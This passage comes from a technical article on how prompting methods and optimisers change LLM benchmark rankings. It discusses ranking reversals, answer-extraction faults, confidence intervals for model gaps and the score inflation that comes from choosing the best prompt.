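All five methods rank the six models in the same order, since scores fall from left to right in every row. But some leads are small. Gemini leads GPT-4o by 0.3 to 2.0 points, and each average has a margin of error of more than 3 points.

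The gaps between models changed a great deal, with weaker models gaining more than stronger ones. With each model on its best prompt, the gap between o3 Mini and Qwen3 4B is 12.8 points, down from 23.1 under the HELM baseline. The gap also narrows in log-odds, from 0.98 to 0.58, so the change isn't an artifact of using percentage points. Choosing the best of five scores after the fact slightly inflates every model's result.

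Nearly all the narrowing came with CoT, which cut the gap by 10 points. The DSPy layout by itself had widened it slightly, and the optimisers removed only about one more point. Average accuracy across all the models and benchmarks also rose most with CoT, going from 60.5% under the HELM baseline to 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with CoT and 66.3% with the optimisers. Aali and colleagues capped outputs at under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so a looser limit might have produced larger effects.

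### Single benchmarks reordered the models

On five of the seven benchmarks, the six models rank in a different order when each uses its best prompt than they do under the HELM baseline.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 0.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3 | 0.60 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 2 | 0.73 |
| Medec | 2 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 1 | 0.87 |
| HeadQA | 0 | 1 |
| MedBullets | 0 | 1 |

First place changed from o3 Mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led 77.1% to 76.3% under the baseline but trailed 78.4% to 80.6% with each model's best prompt. Claude also led by 3.5 to 4.5 points when both models used the same method, whether CoT, BFRS or MIPROv2, so the reversal on MMLU-Pro doesn't come from giving the two models different methods.

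On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini went from leading Claude by 13 points (34.0% to 21.0%) to trailing it by 0.6 (34.7% to 35.3%). Claude led by 1.1 points under CoT and 0.4 under MIPROv2, while o3 Mini led by 0.6 under BFRS, so it seems better to say that a large gap closed than that Claude overtook o3 Mini.

GSM8K had the most reversals. GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% under the baseline prompt but led by 90.7% to 84.2% on their best prompts. The reversal didn't require step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o already led by 84.6% to 77.3% under the structured zero-shot prompt, which changed only the layout and lowered Gemini's score by nearly 7 points.

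Layout also affected scores on GPQA. The gap between o3 Mini and Claude widened from 0.6 points under the baseline (57.6% and 57.0%) to 4.3 on best prompts (68.4% and 64.1%). The new layout alone, without any request for reasoning, produced a gap of 4.5 points, while under BFRS the gap was only 1.4. The new layout also raised Llama 3.3 70B from 40.4% to 55.8% and lowered GPT-4o from 45.5% to 41.7%. Llama's 15-point gain came from the same instruction in a different layout, so it looks more like the formatting and marking effects that Hua and colleagues described than a change in how well the model reasons. Differences in format can therefore easily affect a comparison of prompting methods.

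The most striking reversal on paper is between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 18 times as large.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 4B, baseline | Llama 3.3 70B, baseline | Qwen3 4B, best prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 44.9 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 85.1 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 4.7 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 22.5 |

Each of these benchmarks had 1,000 test questions, so the small model's leads amount to 1, 11 and 2 questions. Catching up from 20 points behind on MMLU-Pro is remarkable, but the lead there means very little. It also depended on the optimiser. Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt based on its failures. Llama then led Qwen by 63.4% to 55.1%, and Claude stayed ahead of o3 Mini by 79.0% to 77.6%.

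Optimisers can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 56.5% with MIPROv2, 12 points below its score with plain CoT. This may be because the search had only 35 questions to draw examples from and 35 to score prompts on, far fewer than the 200 its designers recommend. Aali and colleagues ran each search once, so their results can't be used to estimate how much the outcome varies between searches.

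### Why an average is steadier than its parts

Gemini and GPT-4o kept the same order on average but swapped places on GSM8K. The table shows Gemini's lead over GPT-4o, in points, on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | HELM baseline | Zero-shot CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.9 | 7.7 | +3.8 |
| GPQA | 7.9 | 6.7 | −1.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.9 | −7.6 | −10.5 |
| MedCalc-Bench | −3.0 | −0.3 | +2.7 |
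| Medec | 1.6 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| HeadQA | −2.6 | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| MedBullets | −8.1 | −1.3 | +6.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

The gap changed by as much as 10.5 points on a single benchmark, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. In the earlier formula, each benchmark has its own interaction between model and prompt, and averaging the benchmarks averages these interactions. If the changes in the gap are independent, with a standard deviation of σ on each benchmark, their average over *n* benchmarks has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, or 38% of σ for seven benchmarks. Averaging doesn't shrink a consistent lead of one model over another, so such a lead is easier to see in the average.

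The changes in the table have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a change of about 2 points in the average would have been unsurprising. Gemini's lead was only 0.4 points, so this pair kept its order partly by luck. The lead of o3 Mini over Qwen was much too large for a change of about 2 points to reverse.

With CoT, o3 Mini's lead over Qwen narrowed on all seven benchmarks, for example from 32.2 points to 10.0 on MMLU-Pro and from 16.6 to 14.6 on Medec. Because these changes all went in the same direction, they didn't cancel out in the average, and the average gap shrank by more than 9 points even though the average order didn't change.

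Averaging also helps with other kinds of score, though not always by much. Dalerci and colleagues found an average tau between prompts of 0.68 for a combined score and 0.62 for the individual quality measures.

It doesn't help at all when the models are about equally good. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested five models from 2024, which they kept anonymous, on three public datasets and five from business software. They optimised the instructions separately for each model and compared the ranking before and after. Tau averaged only 0.23. When they optimised examples as well, on the public datasets alone, it averaged 0.36. This is the strongest evidence against stable rankings across methods, but there are several reasons for caution:

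- Some of the datasets were tiny. The test set for one task had 56 questions.
- The models were close together. On OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, four of the five scored between 95.0% and 97.4% before optimisation.
- Some of the gains came from fixing the answer format. On GSM8K, the scoring program took the last number in the reply as the answer. When a model correctly wrote that 91 trees were left after 10 years, the program read 10. The optimised prompt asked for the answer at the end, and that model rose from joint third to first, with 93.0%.
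- The appendix repeats the GSM8K figures in some of the MMLU columns, so readers can't check the MMLU results. Without MMLU, the average tau for instructions alone is 0.21.

The ranking is no more stable when scores are averaged over six of the datasets, leaving out MMLU and a document task where one model gained 49 points. The model that ranked first before optimisation ranked fourth afterwards, and six of the ten pairs of models switched order. However, the five averages were within 2.0 points of one another after optimisation, so the new order reflects only small differences.

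### Seven open models from 2025 and 2026

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared zero-shot, CoT and few-shot CoT prompts on seven open models from Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 families. The main comparison used 238 questions from each of four benchmarks, weighted 40% for GSM8K, 30% for the easier problems in MATH, 20% for ARC-Challenge and 10% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The scores below are calculated from the paper's accuracies and weights.

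| Model | Zero-shot | CoT | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 77.6 | 72.4 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 75.1 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 66.6 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 58.4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.2 | 47.4 | 63.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini Reasoning | 20.3 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 9.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Only the top two models swapped places between zero-shot and CoT, which gives a tau of 0.905. Only the two Qwen models swapped between CoT and few-shot CoT, so tau is again 0.905. Both pairs swapped between zero-shot and few-shot CoT, which gives a tau of 0.810.

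Gemma 4 26B-A4B led its smaller relative by 2.5 points with zero-shot prompts but trailed it by 1.8 with CoT and by 5.9 with few-shot CoT. The zero-shot lead isn't statistically significant after Manik and Wang correct for the number of comparisons. Someone choosing between the two models might reasonably choose by memory requirements instead, since the larger one needs 48 GB and the smaller one 15 GB.

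Tau is high because the two Phi models came last under every method. Among the other five models, the same two swaps give a tau of 0.6.

As in the Stanford study, the ranking on a single benchmark was much less stable than the ranking on the average. On GSM8K, for which Manik and Wang also ran a larger set of 500 questions, Gemma 4 26B-A4B came first with zero-shot prompts (78.0%) and fifth with few-shot CoT (68.4%). Six pairs of models switched order, giving a tau of 0.43. Gemma's fall may have more to do with the length of its answers than with its reasoning. The program limited GSM8K answers to 512 tokens, and in both the 238-question and the 500-question runs, the model took over 60% longer per answer with the few-shot prompt, which suggests that it wrote more.

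The three methods were also more alike than their names suggest. On the mathematics benchmarks, even the zero-shot prompt included an instruction to reason in up to four short steps. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the CoT prompt included an instruction to think step by step but required a one-letter answer with no explanation. When Manik and Wang let four of the models write short reasoning on ARC-Challenge before a clearly marked final answer, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. The high correlations between the methods are therefore weak evidence about what happens when an evaluator switches from direct answers to actual reasoning.

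### Last place for the wrong reason

Phi-4 Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained to reason, scored only 1% to 4% on GSM8K. Manik and Wang found that the scoring program could not extract an answer from 96% to 98% of its replies. The prompt required a final line in a fixed format, but the model wrote a long reasoning trace and usually never reached that line. Its replies averaged about 2,000 characters, or roughly 512 tokens of English, so most of them probably hit the token limit.

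Manik and Wang applied a more lenient program that searched the whole reply for a likely answer, to see what the model might have got right. They used it only for diagnosis.

| Benchmark, zero-shot | Official score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 30.3% | 84.9% |
| GSM8K | 4.2% | 45.4% |
| MATH, easier problems | 3.8% | 45.0% |

With the lenient scores, the model's weighted zero-shot score would be about 50 instead of 10, well above Phi-4 Mini Reasoning's official score. Even the lenient scores may be too low, because a program can't find an answer that the model had no room to write.

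The error on TruthfulQA was in the opposite direction. In Manik and Wang's first version, the right answer was always option A, and Phi-4 Reasoning scored between 99% and 100%. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the scoring program, it scored between 1% and 10% on the same 500 questions, with nearly all its answers missing. The original program may have counted a stray capital A in the model's prose as its answer. The two Qwen models fell from above 96% to between 6% and 20%, again mostly because of missing answers.

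Phi-4 Reasoning ranked last under all three prompting methods because all three had the same length limits and the same strict rules for reading answers. Comparing the rankings can't reveal a fault that all three methods share. The low score still matters for deployment, as Manik and Wang point out, but it doesn't measure how well the model does arithmetic.

### Tests on newer models

The 2026 tests with the widest range of methods or models mostly left out the strongest models. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested eight prompting methods on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For eight models without built-in reasoning, including Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, prompts that asked for reasoning raised average accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points over a direct prompt. For four open reasoning models, from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, no reasoning prompt changed the average by more than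 about half a point. CoT therefore narrowed the average gap between the two groups from 22.6 points to 18.0, which still left the reasoning models well ahead.

Preet and colleagues gave the reasoning models hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only the direct prompt, so they can't say whether CoT would change their order. They did vary the reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning ranked first of 18 configurations, at 73.9%. With reasoning off, it scored 61.2%, behind Llama 4 Maverick at 63.6%. Turning reasoning off lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by only 2.1 points, measured on nine of the benchmarks. For models like these, the reasoning setting may affect rankings as CoT prompts did for earlier models.

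*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., October 2026) is closer in design to the Stanford study. It tested six optimisers, including MIPROv2 and GEPA, on eight fairly cheap models, scoring them on 559 chess puzzles and averaging three runs. With each model's best prompt, two of the 28 pairs of models swapped order, which gives a tau of 0.86. Both swaps involved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which rose from 26.3% to 33.9% and passed GPT-5.6 Luna (31.7%) and Muse Spark 1.2 (32.7%). It led both under four of the optimisers and trailed both under the other two. The five weaker models kept their order and stayed far behind these three.

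Individual tasks still show much larger interactions between model and prompting method. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, reports that at one level of difficulty, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most of the open models lost 14 to 27 points. The reasoning used up the space for the answer at that level, and 11 of the 13 models produced fewer replies in the required format.

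Evaluators of frontier models often have to choose between testing more prompts and testing more models. *ThermoQA* (2026), a thermodynamics benchmark, compares six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a single prompt and leaves prompt sensitivity to future work. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a robotics study from November, covers newer models but varies the reasoning setting, not the prompt. Going from low to high reasoning raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 14.6 points and that of Gemini 4 Argon, which had much less room to improve, by 2.3 points, which shifted the gap between them by 12.3 points.

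## Which ranking reversals are real and which are noise?

Many reported reversals involve models only a point or two apart, such as the two close Gemma 4 models or those in the middle of the MÖVE table. Gaps that small can change sign under the same prompt if the benchmark uses a different sample of questions.

A model with a generalized accuracy of 75% will usually score a little more or less than that on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The standard error, the typical size of this deviation, is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.37 percentage points. If a second model of about the same accuracy answers a different set of 1,000 questions, the two deviations are independent, and the standard error of the gap between the models is √2 times as large, or 1.94 points. About 95% of measured gaps fall within two standard errors, or 3.9 points, of the true gap, so a 3-point lead isn't enough to tell which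 model is better.

### Using the same questions for both models

Benchmarks normally give every model the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise. If the questions happen to be hard, both models' scores fall, and much of that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The gap between two models comes only from the questions that exactly one of the models gets right.

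In this invented example, model A scores 76% and model B scores 75% on the same 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 100 |
| A wrong | 90 | 150 |

The standard error of the gap is now

√((*q* − Δ²) / *n*)

where *q* is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, Δ is the gap, and *n* is the number of questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use this formula to compare two prompts on one model, and it works equally well for two models under one prompt. Here *q* is 0.19 and Δ is 0.01, so the standard error is 1.38 points, compared with 1.92 if the models had answered separate sets. An evaluator with separate sets would need nearly twice as many questions to be as precise.

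The next table shows how often the weaker of two models near 75% would score higher on a test of 1,000 questions. The last column keeps *q* at 0.19.

| True gap, in points | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (either model) | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 29% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.2% |

The evaluator also has to use the pairing in the calculation, because checking whether the scores' separate error bars overlap will miss some real differences.

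Testing two models under two prompts gives a gap in scores for each prompt. The results establish a reversal only if the two gaps point in opposite directions and each is too large to explain by chance. A statistically significant change in the gap isn't enough, because the gap may have narrowed with the same model still ahead.

### How 270 pairs of models fared

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied this standard to 15 small open models from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and Llama 3.2 families. The models date from 2024 and have 135 million to 7 billion parameters. All 15 answered 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge. Eleven also answered the same number from each of MMLU, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.

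Li and Ni tested every question in 16 configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They ran the models on all 16 zero-shot and again two-shot, with the same two solved examples before each question. They used log-likelihood scoring, which picks the most probable answer letter, so repeating a test would give the same result.

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, which makes 210 gaps on ARC-Easy across the two settings. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap and misses the true gap 5% of the time. With 210 intervals, about ten would miss. Li and Ni therefore used simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the gaps at once:

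1. For each pair, setting and question, they subtracted one model's accuracy over the 16 configurations from the other's.
2. The average of these differences over the questions gave the gap, and their spread gave its standard error.
3. They simulated 10,000 sets of 210 random errors, with the same correlations as the real gaps, and recorded the largest error in each set.
4. They found the value that 95% of those largest errors stayed below. On ARC-Easy it was 3.513 standard errors, so every interval extended that far to either side.

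All 210 intervals should then contain their true gaps about 95% of the time. Each pair gets one of three verdicts, depending on where its two intervals lie.

| Verdict | Meaning | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | OpenBookQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Same model ahead in both settings | 93 | 42 | 43 | 43 | 221 |
| Protocol-dependent | One model ahead zero-shot, the other two-shot | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
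| Refused | At least one interval includes zero | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 33 |

Across the pairs, 82% kept the same winner, 6% reversed, and 12% remained undecided. Undecided pairs aren't necessarily tied. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a clear lead of 2.8 points over Falcon3-3B zero-shot, but its two-shot lead of 0.4 points wasn't clear.

The high share of stable pairs partly reflects the choice of models. Average accuracy on ARC-Easy ranged from 25%, which is chance level, to 96%, and no plausible prompt would reverse a gap that large. A pair's ranking can also be stable while the gap changes. Llama-3.2-3B stayed ahead of Llama-3.2-1B in both settings, but its lead widened from 24.8 points to 32.8.

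Chance explains few of these verdicts. When Li and Ni shuffled the models' names on each question, so that no real differences remained, the method found at least one false difference in only 5–7% of the shuffled benchmarks. When they tested ARC-Easy with four new wordings, written after the verdicts were final, only one of the 93 certified pairs changed direction, and all five reversals appeared again.

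### One model behind fifteen reversals

Llama-3.2-3B was one of the two models in 15 of the 16 reversals. On ARC-Easy, its accuracy fell from 88.5% zero-shot to 67.7% two-shot, and four models that had trailed it overtook it. It lost its lead to smaller models on the other three benchmarks in the same way. These 15 reversals are one finding about one model, counted again each time another model overtook it. In the sixteenth, also on ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-0.5B went from leading Qwen2-0.5B by 6.1 points to trailing it by 6.9.

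Li and Ni then tested whether the examples themselves caused the fall or only the way the prompt presented them. In the main experiment, the two examples were in the same message as the question. In a follow-up on ARC-Easy with four of the models, each example was presented as an earlier exchange in the chat, where the user asked a question and the model answered with one letter. The table gives average accuracy over the four wordings, with the options in their original order.

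| Model | Zero-shot | Two-shot, one message | Two-shot, earlier chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3% | 33.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.4% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.5% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Llama-3.2-3B leads Falcon3-3B by 1.8 points zero-shot. With the same two examples added, it trails by 20.9 points when everything is in one message but leads by 1.4 when the examples are earlier chat turns, so this reversal depends on the format. Qwen2.5-0.5B also recovered when the examples were earlier chat turns, so the sixteenth reversal may depend on the format too, but Li and Ni didn't rerun the model it was compared with.

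The size of the drop also depended on how the instructions were worded. With the examples in the same message, Llama-3.2-3B lost 10 to 12 points under three wordings and 51 under the fourth. Log-likelihood scoring can also mark a model wrong on a question it would have answered correctly in writing. The reversals are real in that they would recur with new questions of the same kind, but they are poor evidence that Llama-3.2-3B knows less science than the models that overtook it, or that solved examples make it worse at reasoning.

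Larger models in the same families were much less sensitive. On ARC-Easy, the difference between a model's best and worst configurations, over both settings, was 26 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the 7B model averaged 96%. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception, with a difference of 52 points.

### Why averaging hides a reversal

On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points with zero-shot prompts and led it by 16.6 with two-shot prompts. Its average lead of 6.4 points is far too large to be chance on 2,365 questions, so a test on the average favors Qwen2-1.5B. Someone who relies on that test but uses zero-shot prompts will pick the model that does worse with them.

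With enough questions, averaging the two settings gives a statistically significant winner for almost any reversal, because the average gap is zero only if the two gaps are equal and opposite. Li and Ni averaged them and got a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversals. The exception was the pair of small Qwen models, whose gaps of +6.1 and −6.9 nearly cancel.

Analyzing the two settings separately makes it harder to confirm a stable order, because the gap has to pass the test in both. In simulated benchmarks with stable rankings, the separate analysis gave the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while the averaged analysis found a winner for nearly all of them. That drawback seems acceptable when users choose the setting.

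Li and Ni still average over the wordings and option orders within each setting. They justify this with a rule fixed before they look at the data. Anything a published result would name, such as "two-shot accuracy", gets its own comparison, and everything else goes into the average. The rule is sensible, but averaging can hide reversals between wordings too. On ARC-Easy, five of the 93 certified pairs, all involving a Llama model, changed order under some single configurations.

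Giving two models different prompts causes another error that adding questions can't fix. Li and Ni split each model's 16 configurations into two halves and compared the model's results on one half with its results on the other. The averaged analysis found the model better than itself in 18.7% of the splits, compared with 3.6% for the separate analysis.

### First place among many close models

The more models there are near the top of a ranking, the more likely one of them is to pass the best model by luck. Using data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open models, *The Leaderboard Lottery* estimates that the model in first place was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time. The figure can be near zero when many models are almost tied, because one of the others will nearly always outscore the best one by luck.

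The paper attributes the instability to "prompt resampling". These prompts are almost certainly the benchmark's questions rather than different instructions, since the paper's correction needs only one score per prompt. The result is therefore about sampling error and doesn't show that rewording would change the winner. The correction replaces the single winner with a set of models that should include the best one at least 95% of the time. These sets contained 8 to 35 models.

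*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Each of the 173 entries combines a model with its scaffold, and two entries shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly ranked the entries on smaller samples of the tasks, and from the results they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high and that 13 entries belonged in the top tier. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

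These calculations treat the benchmark's questions as a random sample of one kind of question. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini) shows that model rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects. An interval that accounts only for the choice of questions can therefore be too narrow for predicting which model will do best in a subject the benchmark doesn't cover.

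### Running the same test again

Most models generate text partly at random, so their scores can change when an evaluator repeats a test with the same questions and prompt. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 of them and always gets the same result on the other 800. Its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and the gap between two such models will have a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the gap's standard deviation to 0.3 points, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

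*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Klein and Arora, 2025) ran every test ten times. Its benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and writing, and the models received no solved examples.

| Model | Average score, with margin of error |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.7 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5 ± 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 ± 12.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.7 ± 4.5 |

Only 3 points separate first from last, so these figures don't support any order among the four models. The averages cover all the benchmarks, so some of the ±12.4 margin for Qwen3-235B may come from differences between benchmarks rather than from rerunning the model. The later version of *ReasonBENCH* tests ten models and reports that variation between runs is often large enough to change their ranking.

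Potamitis and colleagues also found an effect much larger than this noise. They compared ten reasoning strategies on a single model from the GPT-4.1 family, then clarified the prompts and improved the program that read the answers. Plain CoT rose from 8.0% to 39.8%. ReAct, a strategy that alternates reasoning with actions, rose only from 31.0% to 39.1%, so it went from leading CoT by 23 points to trailing it by 0.7. Ten runs with the original prompts had given both scores narrow margins of error, but repeating a test doesn't reveal a fault that affects every run.

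### How choosing the best prompt creates false reversals

Evaluators who want each model's best performance often try several prompts and keep the one with the highest score. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same prompt would still score highest on a new sample of questions. The researchers wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU and tested them on Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen2.5 7B, using five random draws of questions.

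With 200 questions per draw, the rankings of the 20 prompts agreed fairly well across draws (average rho of 0.60 to 0.91, depending on the model and benchmark). But the same prompt ranked first in two draws only 0–30% of the time. The weak prompts reliably ranked near the bottom, while the good ones scored too similarly to tell apart.

Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts whose scores vary a lot between draws. In their results, this raised accuracy on a new draw in 6 of 18 cases, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 8, so the benefit is unclear. An unstable choice of prompt may not matter much to a user, because any of several nearly equal prompts will do, but the score reported for the chosen prompt is still a problem.

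If model B's true accuracy is 75% under each of 16 prompts, each score measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.37 points. If the errors are independent, Hu and Tang's figures imply that the highest of the 16 scores will be too high by an average of 1.77 standard errors, or 2.4 points. With four prompts, the average would be 1.03 standard errors, or 1.4 points.

In practice, all the prompts use the same questions, so their scores share some luck. An easy set of questions raises all 16 scores without affecting which is highest, so only the luck that differs between prompts inflates the highest score. If half of the error variance is shared, the expected inflation is 1.77 × 1.37 × √0.5, or 1.7 points.

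Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 76%, and the evaluator tests it with a single prompt. B's best score will average 76.7%, so B will usually appear better than A, although A is better under every prompt. This false reversal can happen even if nobody misreports anything.

Trying 16 prompts on A as well removes most of the bias, but only if the two models' scores are equally noisy. If 80% of the error variance is shared across prompts for A but only 20% for B, A's best score will be 1.1 points too high and B's will be 2.2 points too high, which is enough to erase A's one-point lead. A model whose answers change more from prompt to prompt therefore gains an unfair advantage even when both models are tried with the same number of prompts.

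Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this inflation for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used a search to produce a shortlist of prompts. The highest score on the evaluation questions was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value that gives every prompt on the shortlist almost the same weight. Much of that difference isn't luck, because a good prompt ought to beat the average one. They also chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, repeating this with ten different splits. The highest score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that result, and this smaller gap is probably a better estimate of the inflation.

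The inflation can be very large when there are very few practice questions. Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 on Qwen3.5-4B and compared the score each optimiser used to choose its prompt with accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The table shows GEPA's gains when it chose between prompts using only 16 questions. Models classify questions by type in TREC and classify bank customers' requests in Banking77.

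| Benchmark | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on the 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 questions, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. MIPROv2 similarly appeared to gain 5 points on 16 Banking77 questions, but its chosen prompts were actually 1.6 points worse than the starting one. Careful studies of optimisers, including the GEPA paper, report scores on separate test questions. A reader who sees an optimised weak model ahead of a strong one should check whether the scores come from such questions.

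Developers can introduce the same bias before anyone else sees the results. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. It found that most published scores lie above the median over a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that this needn't be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best. Developers can also choose between models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a company that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before publishing one that took second place. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high.

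Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final prompts on 64 unused questions corrected the average overstatement of the gain, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. They calculate that confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

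## Do stronger or weaker models gain more from prompting?

A new prompt widens the gap between two models if the stronger one gains more points from it, and narrows the gap if the weaker one does. When researchers introduced CoT prompting in 2022, the largest models gained by far the most. In many tests from 2025 and 2026, weaker models gained more, though this is partly because gains were measured in percentage points.

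### In 2022 only large models gained

Wei and colleagues compared few-shot CoT with ordinary few-shot prompts on models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). These are the results on GSM8K, in per cent. The GPT-3 sizes are presumed, because OpenAI hadn't confirmed them.

| Model | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT | Gain |
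|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting widened the gap between the largest and smallest of Google's PaLM models from 13 points to 53. The small model lost accuracy while the large one gained it, so the gap would have widened on any scale used to measure accuracy. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. That threshold is approximate, since the prompting also tripled the score of PaLM 62B.

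Small models did write out reasoning when the examples showed them how, but it was "fluent but illogical", and they did worse than when they answered directly. Two further tests suggest why the quality of the reasoning matters. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation but no steps. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither method did noticeably better than the ordinary prompt, so the benefit seems to come from working out correct steps and then building on them.

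Multi-step problems put weak models at a large disadvantage because every step has to be right. If a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all four right 81% of the time. At 50% per step, that falls to 6%. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from LaMDA 137B, another Google model, and found sound reasoning behind 48 of them. Of 50 wrong answers, about half had only a minor error in the reasoning, and the rest had major errors.

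### Small models have since learned to reason

These results come from models that had little training in writing out solutions. Developers now train even small models on worked reasoning, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is lowering the model size at which CoT starts to work. Llama 3.1 8B can score 81% on GSM8K when simply asked to reason step by step. PaLM 540B, which has over sixty times as many parameters, scored 24 points lower in 2022.

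That figure comes from *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models of similar size but different training. Mathstral 7B is tuned for multi-step mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B is a general model that is strong on reasoning benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 8B is a general model with no particular focus on reasoning.

| GSM8K prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Mathstral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
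|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 88.6 | 83.8 | 67.3 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 90.9 | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Eight solved examples from GSM8K | 82.7 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Eight examples the model solved itself, step by step | 91.5 | 85.5 | 82.0 |

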